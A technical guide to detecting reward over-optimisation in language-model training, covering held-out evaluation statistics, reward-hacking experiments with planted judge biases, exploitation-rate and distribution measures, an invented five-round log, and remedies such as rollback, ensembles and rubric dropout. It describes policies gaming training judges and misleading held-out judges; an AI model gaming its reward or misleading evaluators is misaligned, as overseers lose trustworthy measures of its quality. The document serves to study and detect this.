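Suppose a team scores five equally good checkpoints, each with an independent standard error of 1.1 points, and keeps the one with the highest score. The largest of five independent normal errors averages 1.16 standard errors, so the chosen checkpoint's score is about 1.3 points too high on average. With 20 checkpoints the bias is 2.1 points, and with 100 it is 2.8. Checkpoints from one run usually make similar mistakes on the same prompts, which reduces the bias. If their scoring errors have a correlation of 0.5, the bias with five checkpoints is 0.9 points.

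The choice does no harm here, but the inflated score can mislead the team in the next round. If the next policy is equally good and the team scores it only once, its score will be 1.3 points lower on average, so the round will appear to have made the policy worse.

Russo and Zou (2015), in *How much does your data exploration overfit?*, prove a general limit on this effect:

$$\big|\mathbb{E}[\phi_T - \mu_T]\big| \le SE\,\sqrt{2\, I(T;\phi)}$$

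T is the checkpoint the team chooses, φ_T is its measured score and μ_T is its true quality. I(T; φ) is the mutual information, in nats, between the choice and all the measured scores. It measures how strongly the choice depends on luck in those scores. The bound holds if large errors are no more common than under a normal distribution. When the team picks the highest-scoring of five equally good checkpoints, the mutual information is ln 5, or 1.61 nats, and the bound is 2.0 points, compared with an actual bias of 1.3 points.

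If the team chooses the checkpoint using other prompts, the information is zero and so is the bias. The bias is also small if one checkpoint is so much better that almost any set of prompts would lead to the same choice. Reading a held-out score therefore does no harm unless the score influences later choices, and the information adds up over a series of decisions. In Russo and Zou's worst case, the error grows with the square root of the number of exact scores seen. Adding suitable random noise to each score slows this to the fourth root. Smith (2017), in *Information, Privacy and Stability in Adaptive Data Analysis*, surveys several results based on the same principle, that revealing less in early analyses limits the bias in later ones.

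Aouad and colleagues trace the growth of reward with the square root of KL divergence to this analysis of selection bias. Choosing a checkpoint by its held-out score in effect weakly optimises against that score. Picking the best of five applies at most 1.6 nats of optimisation pressure, whereas a training run can move the policy by tens of nats, so a held-out score should stay reliable for much longer than a training score.

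However, the bound accounts only for chance variation in the measured scores. Choosing the highest-scoring checkpoint every round also favours whatever the held-out judge is biased towards.

### Two ways to make a set last longer

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, designed a reusable holdout called Thresholdout. It needs a working set, which the team can inspect freely, and a locked set of similar examples. For checkpoints, the same held-out judge would score both sets, and a program would follow these steps:

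1. Set a threshold, such as 4 points, and a budget for the number of disagreements allowed.
2. Calculate the checkpoint's average score on both sets.
3. If the averages differ by less than the threshold, with some random noise added to it, report the working-set average.
4. Otherwise, report the locked-set average with random noise added, and reduce the budget by one.
5. Stop answering when the budget runs out.

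As long as the two sets agree, the team learns almost nothing about the locked set and can't overfit to it.

Dwork and colleagues tested this on random data with 10,000 examples in each set. The labels had no connection to the data, so no classifier could be more than 50% accurate. They selected 500 variables whose correlations with the label agreed on both sets, then built a classifier from them. The classifier appeared to be over 63% accurate on an ordinary holdout, which had already helped select the variables. Thresholdout gave a valid estimate.

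The formal guarantee requires far too many examples for most teams. By Dwork and colleagues' formula, keeping 20 answers within 5 points of the truth, with 95% confidence and a budget of one disagreement, takes about 4.5 million examples. They used much looser settings in their experiment and did not intend the theoretical ones for direct use.

The method in Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, is simpler. They designed it for machine-learning competitions, where entrants submit repeatedly and see their scores on a public leaderboard. For checkpoints, it works as follows:

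1. Record the best held-out score so far.
2. Score the new checkpoint without showing anyone the result.
3. If it beats the record by more than a set margin, publish the new score, rounded, and make it the record.
4. Otherwise, publish the old record again.

The version that needs no tuning sets the margin at one standard error of the paired difference between the new checkpoint and the best one. The method assumes that a researcher cares only about whether a model has improved on the previous best, which the machine-learning textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) calls the leaderboard principle.

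To test the Ladder, Blum and Hardt submitted random answers to a leaderboard based on 4,000 labels, kept the submissions that happened to score well, and combined them by majority vote. An ordinary leaderboard scored the combination much better than chance, although it was no better than guessing on new examples. The Ladder showed only a small bias.

The Ladder is poorly suited to detecting over-optimisation because it publishes the same number whether the new checkpoint is slightly better, equally good or much worse. A team can reject the checkpoint on that basis, but needs another held-out set to find out whether quality is falling.

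### How reused sets hold up in practice

Real users of a leaderboard rarely try to exploit it as Blum and Hardt did. The two also examined 1,785 submissions from 200 teams to a Kaggle competition on predicting photo quality. The public leaderboard used 3,600 examples, and the final ranking used 8,400 private ones. The 50 leading submissions did slightly worse on the public examples than on the private ones, although in theory 1,785 submissions could have made the public scores almost meaningless. Random splits of the data produced differences of about the same size.

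Blum and Hardt suggest that people who check only whether their latest attempt beats their previous best are in effect already using the Ladder. The leading submissions also made similar errors, so their scores differed less by chance and picking the highest one overfits less.

This was one competition, which scored predictions against secret, fixed labels. Language-model leaderboards may be less reliable, because public prompts can end up in training data and repeated selection can favour models that benefit from a judge's biases. Within a single training project, a few dozen choices are unlikely to make a set of several thousand prompts unreliable, so the judge's bias is probably the greater danger. Small validation sets are an exception. Yuan and colleagues compared checkpoints on 253 prompts, which gives a standard error of 3.1 points at a 50% win rate. If the errors were independent,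 the best-scoring of five equally good checkpoints would look 3.7 points too good on average.

### Testing after every round

Testing after every round raises the chance of a false alarm, even if the team never chooses between checkpoints. If each test has a 5% false-alarm rate and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm after k rounds is 1 − 0.95^k, which is 23% for five rounds and 40% for ten. Testing four measures in each of five rounds makes 20 tests, which raises the chance to 64%.

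The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of planned tests. For five rounds, the team would act only on a fall that had less than a 1% chance of appearing if quality hadn't changed. The overall false-alarm rate then stays below 5%, whether or not the tests are independent. With 2,000 prompts and a fixed 50% baseline, the fall needed to trigger an alarm rises from 1.8 points to 2.6. To keep an 80% chance of detecting a real 2-point fall, the set must grow from 3,900 prompts to about 6,300.

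Holm's method, which Aouad and colleagues used to compare scaling formulas, is less strict. It tests the smallest p-value against 5%/k, the next against 5%/(k − 1), and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. It needs all the p-values at once, so it suits several measures in the same round better than one measure over several rounds.

Neither correction removes the bias that comes from choosing checkpoints on the same prompts. Dwork and colleagues point out that ordinary corrections for multiple tests assume the choice of what to test doesn't depend on earlier results from the same data.

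### Dividing the prompts into three sets

A team can avoid most of these problems by splitting its held-out prompts at random before training starts, keeping prompts from the same conversation together. The sizes below assume that policies are compared directly, each comparison is scored as a win or a loss, and the team plans to make five decisions.

| Set | When to open it | Purpose | Prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
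| Watch set | Every round, and at checkpoints within a round | Choose a candidate and spot possible problems | 2,000 |
| Decision set | When accepting or rejecting a round | Test whether the candidate is worse than the current policy | 6,300 |
| Final set | Once, after the last choice | Estimate the quality of the finished policy | 2,000 |

The team can set a sensitive alarm on the watch set, because a false alarm only leads to a closer look. The set's scores will gradually become too optimistic, so the team shouldn't report them as a measure of the policy's quality.

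A script or someone outside the training team should report only whether the candidate passed on the decision set. Five pass-or-fail results have 32 possible combinations, so they reveal at most ln 32, or 3.5 nats, of information. Russo and Zou's bound then limits the average bias in the chosen policy's score on that set to 1.7 points, however the team uses the results. The team should replace the set after the fifth decision. A team that can't collect 6,300 prompts could accept a higher risk of missing small falls and use about 2,800, which is enough to detect a 3-point fall with the same safeguards.

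The final set should use different prompts and a different judge, preferably a human one, because the earlier choices may have favoured checkpoints that suit the first judge's biases. If a poor result leads the team to choose another checkpoint, the final set has become a decision set, and the team needs new prompts for an unbiased estimate.

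## Reading the training score against the held-out score

The basic test for over-optimisation is to plot the training score and the held-out score at every checkpoint and look for the point where the training score keeps rising while the held-out score falls. Only the direction of each curve matters. The distance between the curves means little by itself, because a strict judge gives every answer a lower mark than a lenient one would.

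| Training score | Held-out score | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Rises | The answers are improving, or both scorers share a bias |
| Rises | Stays flat | Improvement has stopped, or is too small to detect |
| Rises | Falls | Over-optimisation, unless the held-out judge's own errors have changed |
| Falls | Falls | Unstable training or a fault in the pipeline |

### When a falling curve can mislead

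Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, defend this test with an argument about bias. Suppose the held-out judge marks every answer 5 points too low. Its curve is then 5 points too low throughout, but it still rises and falls with true quality. If H is the held-out score, Q the true quality and b the judge's average error, then H = Q + b, and the change between two checkpoints is

$$\Delta H = \Delta Q + \Delta b$$

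With a constant error, Δb is zero, so a falling score means falling quality.

Yang and colleagues concede that the argument fails if the judge's errors change with the policy. The average error can change even if the judge applies the same rule throughout. Suppose the held-out judge deducts 10 points for an unnecessary closing summary, and training raises the share of answers with one from 10% to 60%. The average deduction grows from 1 point to 6, so the held-out curve falls by 5 points even if nothing else has changed. That fall is misleading only if the summaries don't deserve the deduction.

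A team can check for this by scoring answers with and without summaries separately. In the example, the average score within each group stays the same, and only the share of answers with summaries changes. If the score also falls among answers without summaries, the judge's dislike of summaries can't explain the whole decline.

Yang and colleagues looked for similar evidence in their own runs. At step 600 of a medical run, the training judge accepted 41.5% of criteria that the held-out judge rejected, while the reverse happened for only 2.5%. The late answers were also mostly repeated headings and placeholder lists. Both findings suggest that the policy had learned shortcuts that satisfied the training judge, and that the decline was not just a quirk of the held-out judge.

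### Two sets of training curves

Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, using GPT-4o-mini to grade each answer against a rubric. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the same answers to new medical or scientific questions. The stronger judge cost 20 times as much, so they used it only for evaluation.

In the 8-billion-parameter medical run, both scores rose at first. The held-out score peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score climbed to 72%. The gap between them widened from 29 to 44 points. The table gives the held-out scores for all three model sizes.

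| Policy size | Medical, peak | Medical, average of steps 400–600 | Science, peak | Science, average of steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 31.2% | 28.2% | 67.5% | 50.4% |
| 4 billion | 27.9% | 23.2% | 63.2% | 41.6% |
| 1.7 billion | 19.8% | 16.3% | 50.3% | 34.4% |

The peak is the highest of about 30 noisy readings, so luck accounts for part of each fall from it. Luck could explain much of a three-point fall in a single medical run, but it is a less likely explanation for falls at all three model sizes. It is very unlikely to explain the science results, where the largest model's held-out score fell by 21.5 points, to about 46% at step 600. With 368 test questions, the standard error is at most 2.6 points.

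Besides flawed scoring, the length limit may have contributed to the science result. Late in that training, every answer reached the limit, and an answer that is cut off can miss criteria for that reason alone. A higher limit might have reduced the fall, but the training judge's score still did not reveal the problem.

Mahmoud and colleagues found a milder decline when they used GPT-4o-mini as the scorer for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. For the medical run, a panel of three stronger judges applied the rubrics to test prompts, and GPT-4.1 graded answers to 1,000 HealthBench questions. The last column shows a second run with a more accurate scorer, GPT-OSS-120B.

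| Step | Panel, weak scorer | HealthBench, weak scorer | HealthBench, strong scorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24.6% | 21.4% | 21.4% |
| 100 | 33.2% | 25.5% | 26.6% |
| 200 | 36.5% | 29.3% | 30.3% |
| 250 | 37.9% | 29.1% | 30.7% |
| 300 | 36.9% | 28.2% | 31.7% |
| 350 | 37.9% | 28.5% | 31.9% |
| 400 | 36.5% | 28.0% | 31.3% |
| 450 | 36.0% | 27.7% | 31.6% |

With the weak scorer, the HealthBench score peaked at step 200, but the panel's score was highest between steps 250 and 350. The peak therefore depends on the measurement and is better reported as a range of steps than as a single step.

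By step 450, the policy had lost 1.5 of the 7.8 points it had gained on HealthBench, or 19%. (The paper reports 25%, which doesn't match its figures.) If individual scores have a standard deviation of 30 points, which is a guess, each average has a standard error of about one point, so this fall alone is weak evidence. The comparison between the two runs is more convincing, because the strong scorer's lead grew from 1.0 point at step 200 to 3.9 at step 450.

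These two papers do not independently confirm each other. Both come from Scale AI and share an author, and both used GPT-4o-mini as a scorer with rubrics from the same collection. With one exception, each configuration in either paper was also trained only once.

### When exploitation begins

In ordinary training, nobody knows all of a judge's biases, so it is hard to say when a policy starts to exploit them. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* by adding a bias themselves. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on rubric scores from a larger Qwen judge, and added a bonus of 0.5 whenever an answer had a chosen feature, such as certain words or self-praise. The score without the bonus served as the held-out score.

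In six of the eight runs, the policy learned to collect the bonus, and the training score kept rising while the score without the bonus stalled or fell. To determine when this began, Wang and colleagues smoothed two curves, the gap between the scores and the share of high-scoring answers with the feature. They found the first step at which both curves passed their thresholds, repeated this with 12 pairs of thresholds, and took the most common step.

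Exploitation started anywhere from step 68 to step 478. Even the same kind of bias, a preference for certain words, took 116 steps to show up in training on general instructions and 460 in training on medical questions. Exploitation tended to start earlier when the feature the bias favoured was already more common in good answers than in bad ones, probably because ordinary improvement then made the feature more common too. The first bias a policy exploits may therefore be one that looks harmless because the feature it favours usually accompanies quality.

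In five of the six runs, the share of answers with the feature then rose by at least 40% within 100 steps. A team that measures only at the end of a long round could miss both the peak and the start of the decline.

### From training steps to rounds

All these curves come from checkpoints within single runs against a fixed scorer, so "step 240" doesn't correspond to any number of rounds. Curves plotted across rounds can be read the same way if the scorer stays the same, because several rounds then amount to one long optimisation.

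If the team retrains the scorer between rounds, it can't compare training scores across rounds directly, because each scorer has its own scale. Instead, it should save each policy's answers to a fixed set of prompts and have the latest scorer grade them all. The scorer stays the same within each round, so the team can still compare changes in the training and held-out scores between checkpoints.

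In the four-round experiment by Wolf and colleagues, the training and gold scores still diverged within every round, even though retraining the scorer narrowed the gap. If the scores diverge late in a round, that is therefore a reason to end that round sooner, but it doesn't show that the next round will fail with a retrained scorer.

### Why a joint rise proves so little

A rise in both scores is only weak evidence that a round was safe, although a fall in the held-out score is strong evidence that it did harm. Suppose half of a team's candidate rounds are harmful, and the held-out score falls after 60% of the harmful rounds and 5% of the harmless ones. A fall then raises the chance that a round was harmful from 50% to 92%, while the absence of a fall lowers it only to 30%. If the held-out judge shares so many of the scorer's biases that its score falls after only 20% of harmful rounds,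 a fall still raises the chance of harm to 80%, but the absence of one lowers it only to 46%.

In one clear case from the planted-bias experiment, a held-out judge failed to detect harm. The models in these results were trained on general instructions and tested on instruction following and the broader Arena-Hard benchmark.

| Training | Instruction following | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 31.7 | 10.3 |
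| No planted bias | 33.3 | 8.5 |
| Bonus for self-praise | 23.7 | 10.5 |
| Bonus for certain words | 27.3 | 9.5 |
| Bonus for a format | 27.3 | 7.0 |

The model that learned to praise itself lost 8 points on instruction following, yet it scored slightly higher on Arena-Hard than the starting model and 2 points higher than the model trained without a bias. Wang and colleagues suggest that the Arena-Hard judge also gives higher scores for some of the habits these models learned. Differences of a point or two could be chance, but a team that used only Arena-Hard would have had no reason to stop training.

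In the experiment with reasoning judges, Liu and colleagues found both patterns using the same held-out gold judge, GPT-OSS-120B. They trained smaller Qwen3 judges to imitate it, some of which gave a score immediately while others wrote out their reasoning first. For policies trained against the judges that scored immediately, the training score rose while the gold score fell. Policies trained against the reasoning judges scored highly with both their training judge and the gold judge.

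The policies behind the second result had learned to mislead judges instead of doing the task well. The gold judge did not detect this, even though its instructions included a rule against answers designed to win high scores. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, an 8-billion-parameter Llama policy beat Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time on the creative-writing part of a newer version of Arena-Hard, an implausible result for such a small model.

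The small judges were trained on the gold judge's scores, and the reasoning judges were also trained on its written reasoning, so it isn't surprising that they shared its weaknesses. GPT-4.1 was a separate check, but it comes from the same company as the gold judge. Ordinary accuracy tests were little help as a warning, because the two kinds of small judge had much closer levels of agreement with the gold judge after training than before.

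Mahmoud and colleagues found that a held-out judge can also be misled if it uses the same rubric as in training. When the training and held-out scores rise together, the result is more reassuring if the held-out score comes from people or answer keys.

### The exploitation rate

The average held-out score mixes recent changes with everything the starting model could already do. Mahmoud and colleagues devised a measure that looks only at what training has just taught the policy. It works with any scorer that checks separate criteria:

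1. At each checkpoint, the policy answers the same test prompts (they used 300, every 25 steps).
2. The training judge marks each criterion as met or not met.
3. The team lists the new credits, meaning criteria that the training judge accepts now but rejected at the previous checkpoint.
4. A panel of three stronger judges checks the same answers.
5. The exploitation rate is the share of new credits, by rubric weight, that all three reject.

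If the training judge gives 100 new credits of equal weight and the panel unanimously rejects 39, the rate is 39%. The measure should understate the true rate of mistakes, because a credit stands if even one panel judge accepts it. On answers graded by medical and science experts, the panel's unanimous rejections matched the experts' fairly well, scoring about 80 out of 100 on a standard measure of agreement.

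With the weak scorer, the share of new credits given for things the panel thought the policy hadn't done rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. In medicine, it also rose by about 25 points for larger policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters. With the strong scorer, the share stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend.

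The exploitation rate can rise even if the policy isn't learning to exploit anything. Suppose the policy fails 1,000 criteria at every checkpoint, and the training judge wrongly accepts a random 10% of them each time. Of these 100 errors, 90 are new at each checkpoint. If the policy also meets 140 new criteria, the rate is 90/230, or 39%. If it later meets only 50 new criteria, the rate rises to 90/140, or 64%, although the judge's error rate hasn't changed.

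Random errors can't fully explain the rise in the real runs, because they would not make the training score climb sharply while the panel's score levelled off. A team should also track the total number of criteria that the training judge accepts and the panel rejects. That total stays at 100 in the example, but if it grows in a real run, the policy is getting more undeserved credit.

A person can also learn what to look for from the rejected credits. Mahmoud and colleagues sorted about 53,000 of them by the judge's mistake. In 36%, the judge accepted part of a requirement as the whole, such as when an answer covered one of two required points. In 35%, it gave credit for something the answer only implied or left unsupported. In the other 29%, it accepted something related to the required point but not the point itself. These shares hardly changed during training, so reading a few dozen early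 cases should give a good idea of later ones.

### The self-internalisation gap

The same researchers also propose a signal that needs no outside judge. It measures how close the policy's normal answers have come to the answers it gives when it can see the rubric:

1. The policy receives each test prompt together with its rubric and writes several answers (they used 10 for each of 300 prompts).
2. The team calculates the average log-probability per token of those answers with the rubric in the prompt.
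3. It repeats the calculation for the same answers without the rubric.
4. It subtracts the first figure from the second and averages the result over all answers.

In symbols,

$$\Delta = \text{average of }\big[\ell(y \mid x) - \ell(y \mid x, C)\big]$$

where x is the prompt, C its rubric, y an answer written with the rubric in view, and ℓ the average log-probability per token. The gap is normally negative. At −0.3, the typical token is about 26% less likely without the rubric. A gap near zero means that the policy would write much the same answers without seeing the criteria.

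In the four main runs, the correlation between this gap and the panel's score was between 0.91 and 0.97. This is limited evidence, because any two curves that rise quickly and then flatten will correlate strongly. The timing of the peaks is better evidence. In every run, the gap came closest to zero within 100 steps of the panel's peak, while the training score was highest at or near the last checkpoint.

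Mahmoud and colleagues ruled out two simpler explanations for why the gap closed. The panel's score for answers written with the rubric stayed between 75% and 83% in the medical run, so the gap did not close because those answers got worse. Length does not explain it either, because answers in medicine grew much longer with both scorers (4.1 times longer with the weak one and 2.8 times with the strong one), but the gap stopped closing only with the weak one.

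The benefit of using this signal was modest. In the medical runs with the weak scorer, at three policy sizes, the checkpoint chosen with it had a panel score at most 0.13% below that of the best checkpoint. Choosing by the training score gave a panel score 0.45% to 1.81% below the best. The signal would be more valuable in a run with a steeper decline, like the science runs in *Rubric Dropout*.

The signal also depends on the rubric being right. With the strong scorer, the gap kept closing until the end of training, even though judges who weren't given the rubric preferred the original model. The signal can therefore show when a policy stops improving on the rubric, but not when satisfying the rubric stops being useful. Teams whose scorer has no written criteria can't use the signal in this form.

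### Comparing the whole range of scores

Averages can hide a small group of answers that the training scorer rates far too highly. These matter because training pushes hardest towards the highest scores. Wolf and colleagues therefore compared the full distributions of training and gold scores, using a statistic called maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

1. The policy answers a set of prompts not used in training.
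2. Both scorers grade the answers.
3. The team rescales each scorer's results to an average of zero and a standard deviation of one, so that a more generous scale doesn't count as disagreement.
4. It calculates how similar scores are within each set and between the two sets.

If s and s′ are two training scores and g and g′ are two gold scores, the statistic is

$$\text{MMD}^2 = \text{avg } k(s,s') + \text{avg } k(g,g') - 2\,\text{avg } k(s,g)$$

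The function k is 1 when two scores are identical and approaches 0 as they move apart. If the distributions are the same, the terms cancel and the result is zero.

Suppose that, after rescaling, one scorer gives half the answers −1 and half +1, while the other gives 90% of them −0.33 and 10% a score of 3. Both sets of scores have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so comparing those figures doesn't show how they differ. With k(a, b) = e^(−(a−b)²/2), MMD² is about 0.28, because the second scorer has a small group of very high scores that the first lacks.

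In every round of the four-round experiment, the discrepancy fell at first but rose again once the policy had moved far from the supervised model. It rose fastest in round 1. The average scores did not show this discrepancy.

MMD has a serious limitation, because it doesn't take into account which answer received which score. If one scorer gives three answers −1, 0 and 1, and another gives the same answers 1, 0 and −1, they rank the answers in opposite orders, yet their score distributions are identical and the discrepancy is zero. The experiment also suggests that a low value isn't enough. When Wolf and colleagues trained the scorer on only the newest labels, the discrepancy stayed low throughout round 4, but the policy's gold scores were lower than with pooled labels. A team should also calculate the correlation between the two scorers across individual answers, which would be −1 in the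 three-answer example.

### A log of five rounds

In practice, teams often have to make decisions based on score changes too small to be certain about. In this invented log, a team ran five rounds against a fixed scorer and compared each round's policy with the starting model on the same 2,000 prompts.

| Round | Training score | Held-out win rate | Change in win rate | Mean length in words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
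| 1 | 0.8 | 58% | +8 | 210 |
| 2 | 1.3 | 63% | +5 | 250 |
| 3 | 1.7 | 65% | +2 | 320 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 64% | −1 | 430 |
| 5 | 2.2 | 60% | −4 | 560 |

With hindsight, the policy peaked at round 3, but the team couldn't have been sure of that after round 4. If results on the same prompt have a correlation of 0.5 between rounds, the difference between two rounds has a standard error of about 1.1 points, so a change must be at least 1.8 points to pass a one-sided test at the 5% level. The 1-point fall in round 4 is well below that threshold. If the true fall was one point, the test had only a 24% chance of detecting it.

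The 4-point fall in round 5 is 3.7 standard errors. Even if the results on shared prompts were uncorrelated, it would be 2.6 standard errors, which is still significant after correcting for five tests. By waiting for a significant fall, this team therefore runs an extra round, in which the policy loses four more points.

The gains shrink from 8 points to 5 to 2 before round 4, which is only weak evidence that the win rate was about to fall. Continuing the pattern predicts a 1-point fall, but that forecast combines three noisy win rates and has a standard error of about 2.9 points, so a 5-point gain or a 6-point fall would also have been plausible.

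Answer length grew by 19% in round 2, 28% in round 3 and 34% in round 4, while the gain in win rate disappeared. So before starting round 5, the team could compare the policies from rounds 3 and 4 on prompts where their answers have similar lengths, and read some of the answers that grew the most.

### Stop at a proven loss, or without a proven gain

A team that stops only once a loss is proven assumes that another round is safe until the data show otherwise. With the scores in this log, the team would run all five rounds, then go back to the round 3 policy and discard two rounds of work. If it hadn't kept that checkpoint, it would be left with a policy 5 points worse.

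The opposite rule is to stop unless the latest round brought a proven gain. Round 3 passes, because its 2-point gain is just above the 1.8-point threshold. Round 4 doesn't, so the team stops there and keeps the round 3 policy, discarding one round instead of two.

This rule can also end training too early. If every round truly adds 2 points, each has a 59% chance of producing a proven gain, and the chance of getting through three rounds is about 20%. If the true gain is 1 point, the chance of a proven gain is 24% per round. The team would need about 14,000 prompts to detect a 1-point gain 80% of the time.

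As a compromise, a team can compare each policy with the one from two rounds earlier. A series that adds 2 points per round then has a 98% chance of passing each test, and one that adds 1 point has a 59% chance. In the log, round 3 passes because it is 7 points better than round 1. Round 4 is only 1 point better than round 2, so it fails, and training stops at the same place as under the stricter rule. A large gain in one round can hide a loss in the next, so a team should still stop at once if a single round shows a proven loss.

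The stricter rule is the better default for a fixed scorer, because each round tends to add less than the one before and stopping somewhat early does less harm than stopping late. With a retrained scorer and new labels, later rounds are more likely to add small gains, so the two-round comparison makes more sense.

Neither rule helps if the held-out judge shares the scorer's bias. If this judge had also preferred longer answers, the win rates might have been 58, 63, 66, 69 and 72%, and every round would have passed both rules. Only the length column would have shown a change worth investigating. The team should set limits in advance for features it can count. For example, whenever average length has grown by more than a quarter, someone could read a sample of answers before the next round. In this log, that limit would have triggered a review after round 3, when the policy was at its best.

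## What to do when the held-out score falls

When the held-out score falls while the training score keeps rising, the team should first return to the last checkpoint before the fall, then look for the cause. Rolling back unnecessarily loses some time, but continuing to train an over-optimised policy may damage it permanently. Wolf and colleagues found that policies that had over-optimised in an early round often did not recover even after the scorer was retrained.

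Random error makes the exact peak of the held-out score uncertain. If several checkpoints have scores too close to tell apart, the earliest is the safest choice, because it has moved least from the starting model and had the least training in which to develop unmeasured faults.

The rollback should also restore the reference model and the optimiser's state. If the recipe resets the reference each round and the team restores only the policy, the KL penalty will pull the restored policy back towards the damaged version. The team should keep the failed policy, because its answers are the best evidence of what went wrong.

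### Finding the cause

Five checks separate the main causes. Only the last needs human labels.

1. Score the old policy's saved answers again with the held-out judge. If the same answers now get a clearly different average, the judge has changed, perhaps because its provider updated the model.
2. Look for mechanical faults, such as answers cut off at the length limit or a wrong prompt template.
3. Have the held-out judge compare the two policies on the training prompts as well as on new ones. If the new policy is better on the training prompts but worse on the new ones, the training prompts are probably stale.
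4. Compare old and new answers of similar length.
5. Ask people to compare the answers on which the two scorers disagree most.

Suppose the new policy wins 44% of comparisons with the old one. It wins 50% of the half in which the two answers have similar lengths, and 38% of the half in which its answer is much longer. The fall then comes entirely from the longer answers. If the new policy had also won only 44% of the similar-length pairs, length could not explain the fall. The team should sample several answers per prompt from each policy and match lengths within each prompt, because otherwise the similar-length pairs may come from easier prompts.

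This comparison can't show whether the scorer likes length too much or the held-out judge likes it too little, so people have to settle the question. To find the most useful pairs, the team can calculate for each prompt

$$D = \frac{\Delta S}{\sigma_S} - \frac{\Delta H}{\sigma_H}$$

where ΔS is the change in training score from the old answer to the new one, ΔH is the change in held-out score, and each σ is the standard deviation of those changes. From the pairs with the largest D, the team picks 50 in which the scorer prefers the new answer and the held-out judge prefers the old one. People then compare the answers without knowing which policy wrote them.

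If they choose the old answer in 33 or more of the 50 pairs, the scorer is probably at fault, and if they choose the new answer that often, the held-out judge probably is. A split at least that uneven, either way, would happen by chance only about 3% of the time. A more even split suggests the disagreement is mostly noise, or that the scorer and the judge are each wrong about half the time. Because these pairs were chosen for having the largest D, estimating how common each fault is also requires reading a random sample.

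### Matching the remedy to the cause

If the scorer has several faults, or one that nobody can describe, collecting new labels is usually the best remedy. Labellers should compare the failed policy's answers with the restored policy's answers to the same prompts. These pairs give the new scorer examples of the old one's errors. Some pairs should come from prompts chosen at random, because a scorer trained only on cases where the shorter answer wins may learn that shorter is always better. The 50 diagnostic pairs are far too few to train a new scorer, because Gao and colleagues' scorers needed about 2,000 comparisons to do much better than chance.

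A stronger scorer makes sense if the current one still makes the same mistakes after training on the new labels. If people can identify a single bias, such as a preference for long answers, correcting it directly takes less work than replacing the scorer.

Stale prompts need replacing, but there is little evidence on how much this helps. Liu and colleagues found that further passes over their first batch of preference pairs brought no significant gain, whereas labelling new answers each round did. That comparison changed the answers as well as the amount of training, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the prompts. A cleaner test is to rerun the failed round from the restored checkpoint with new prompts and everything else unchanged.

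If the held-out judge was at fault, the team should replace it and score all the saved checkpoints again. Training can resume from the newer policy if the fall disappears. If the held-out score peaked partway through the round, the team can end the next round sooner or raise λ, the weight of the KL penalty.

### Combining several scorers

An ensemble is a group of scorers whose scores are combined into one. Coste and colleagues tested three ways of combining k scores r₁ to r_k:

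$$r_{\text{mean}} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_i r_i \qquad r_{\text{worst}} = \min_i r_i \qquad r_{\text{var}} = r_{\text{mean}} - w\,\frac{1}{k}\sum_i (r_i - r_{\text{mean}})^2$$

The last formula subtracts a weight w times the variance of the scores. Suppose five scorers all give answer A a score of 1, while four of them give answer B 0.5 and the fifth mistakenly gives it 5.

| Method | Answer A | Answer B | Winner |
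|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.00 | 1.40 | B |
| Worst case | 1.00 | 0.50 | A |
| Variance penalty, w = 0.1 | 1.00 | 1.08 | B |
| Variance penalty, w = 0.5 | 1.00 | −0.22 | A |

The worst-case method resists the error if at least one scorer is right, but it can reject a good answer that one scorer underrates. The effect of the variance penalty depends on its weight, w.

For best-of-n with up to 12,500 answers per prompt, ensembles raised the final gold score by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% when a quarter of the labels were wrong. These figures compare final scores, so a team could have got part of the gain with a single scorer by stopping at its peak. With PPO and no KL penalty, the worst-case and variance-penalised scores reduced over-optimisation but did not eliminate it. Ensembles of four or five scorers did about equally well, and noticeably better than ensembles of three.

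Later results are less encouraging. Coste and colleagues trained their scorers on one gold model's labels with random errors added, and ensembles are good at removing random errors. Eisenstein and colleagues used human preferences. In best-of-n summarisation with their largest scorers, the win rate over the supervised model was 85.3% with a single scorer, 87.3% with an ensemble of five that shared their pretraining, and 90% with an ensemble of five that were pretrained separately. Under reinforcement learning, held-out scores still fell in many runs that used ensembles with shared pretraining. With separately pretrained ensembles, they fell only when the scorers were the smallest size.

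An ensemble can detect an error only if its members score it differently. All the scorers in Eisenstein and colleagues' ensembles gave higher scores to lists and long summaries, so combining them did not help. When the researchers trained for factual accuracy instead, every scorer rated short summaries with fewer numbers more highly, because they contain less that could be wrong.

Taking the lowest score can also fail because Bradley-Terry training fixes only the differences between a scorer's own scores. One scorer's scores may all be 10 points lower than another's, so the lowest score always comes from the same scorer and the others have no effect. Eisenstein and colleagues prevented this by adding a small penalty during reward-model training that pulls the two scores in each pair towards a sum of zero.

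Language-model judges have the same weakness. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a model using other models' evaluations of its solutions instead of using correct answers. With several evaluators, the reward curve was smoother than with one, but late in training the reward still rose while accuracy on GSM8K's school mathematics problems fell.

### Rubric Dropout

For scorers that use a rubric, Yang and colleagues propose randomly dropping a fraction f of each prompt's criteria at every training step and calculating the score from the rest. The method always keeps at least three criteria. All answers to the same prompt are scored on the same criteria, so their scores remain comparable. The method needs no extra judge calls, and the held-out evaluation uses the full rubric.

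Dropout makes it harder for the policy to gain from a trick that satisfies only one criterion. Suppose two answers each lead their rivals by 4 points, one because of a single criterion and the other because of four criteria worth 1 point each. If each criterion has a 50% chance of being dropped, both leads average 2 points, but the first has a standard deviation of 2 from step to step and the second only 1. The policy therefore gets a steadier signal from broad improvements. Yang and colleagues offer this as an intuition, not a proven explanation.

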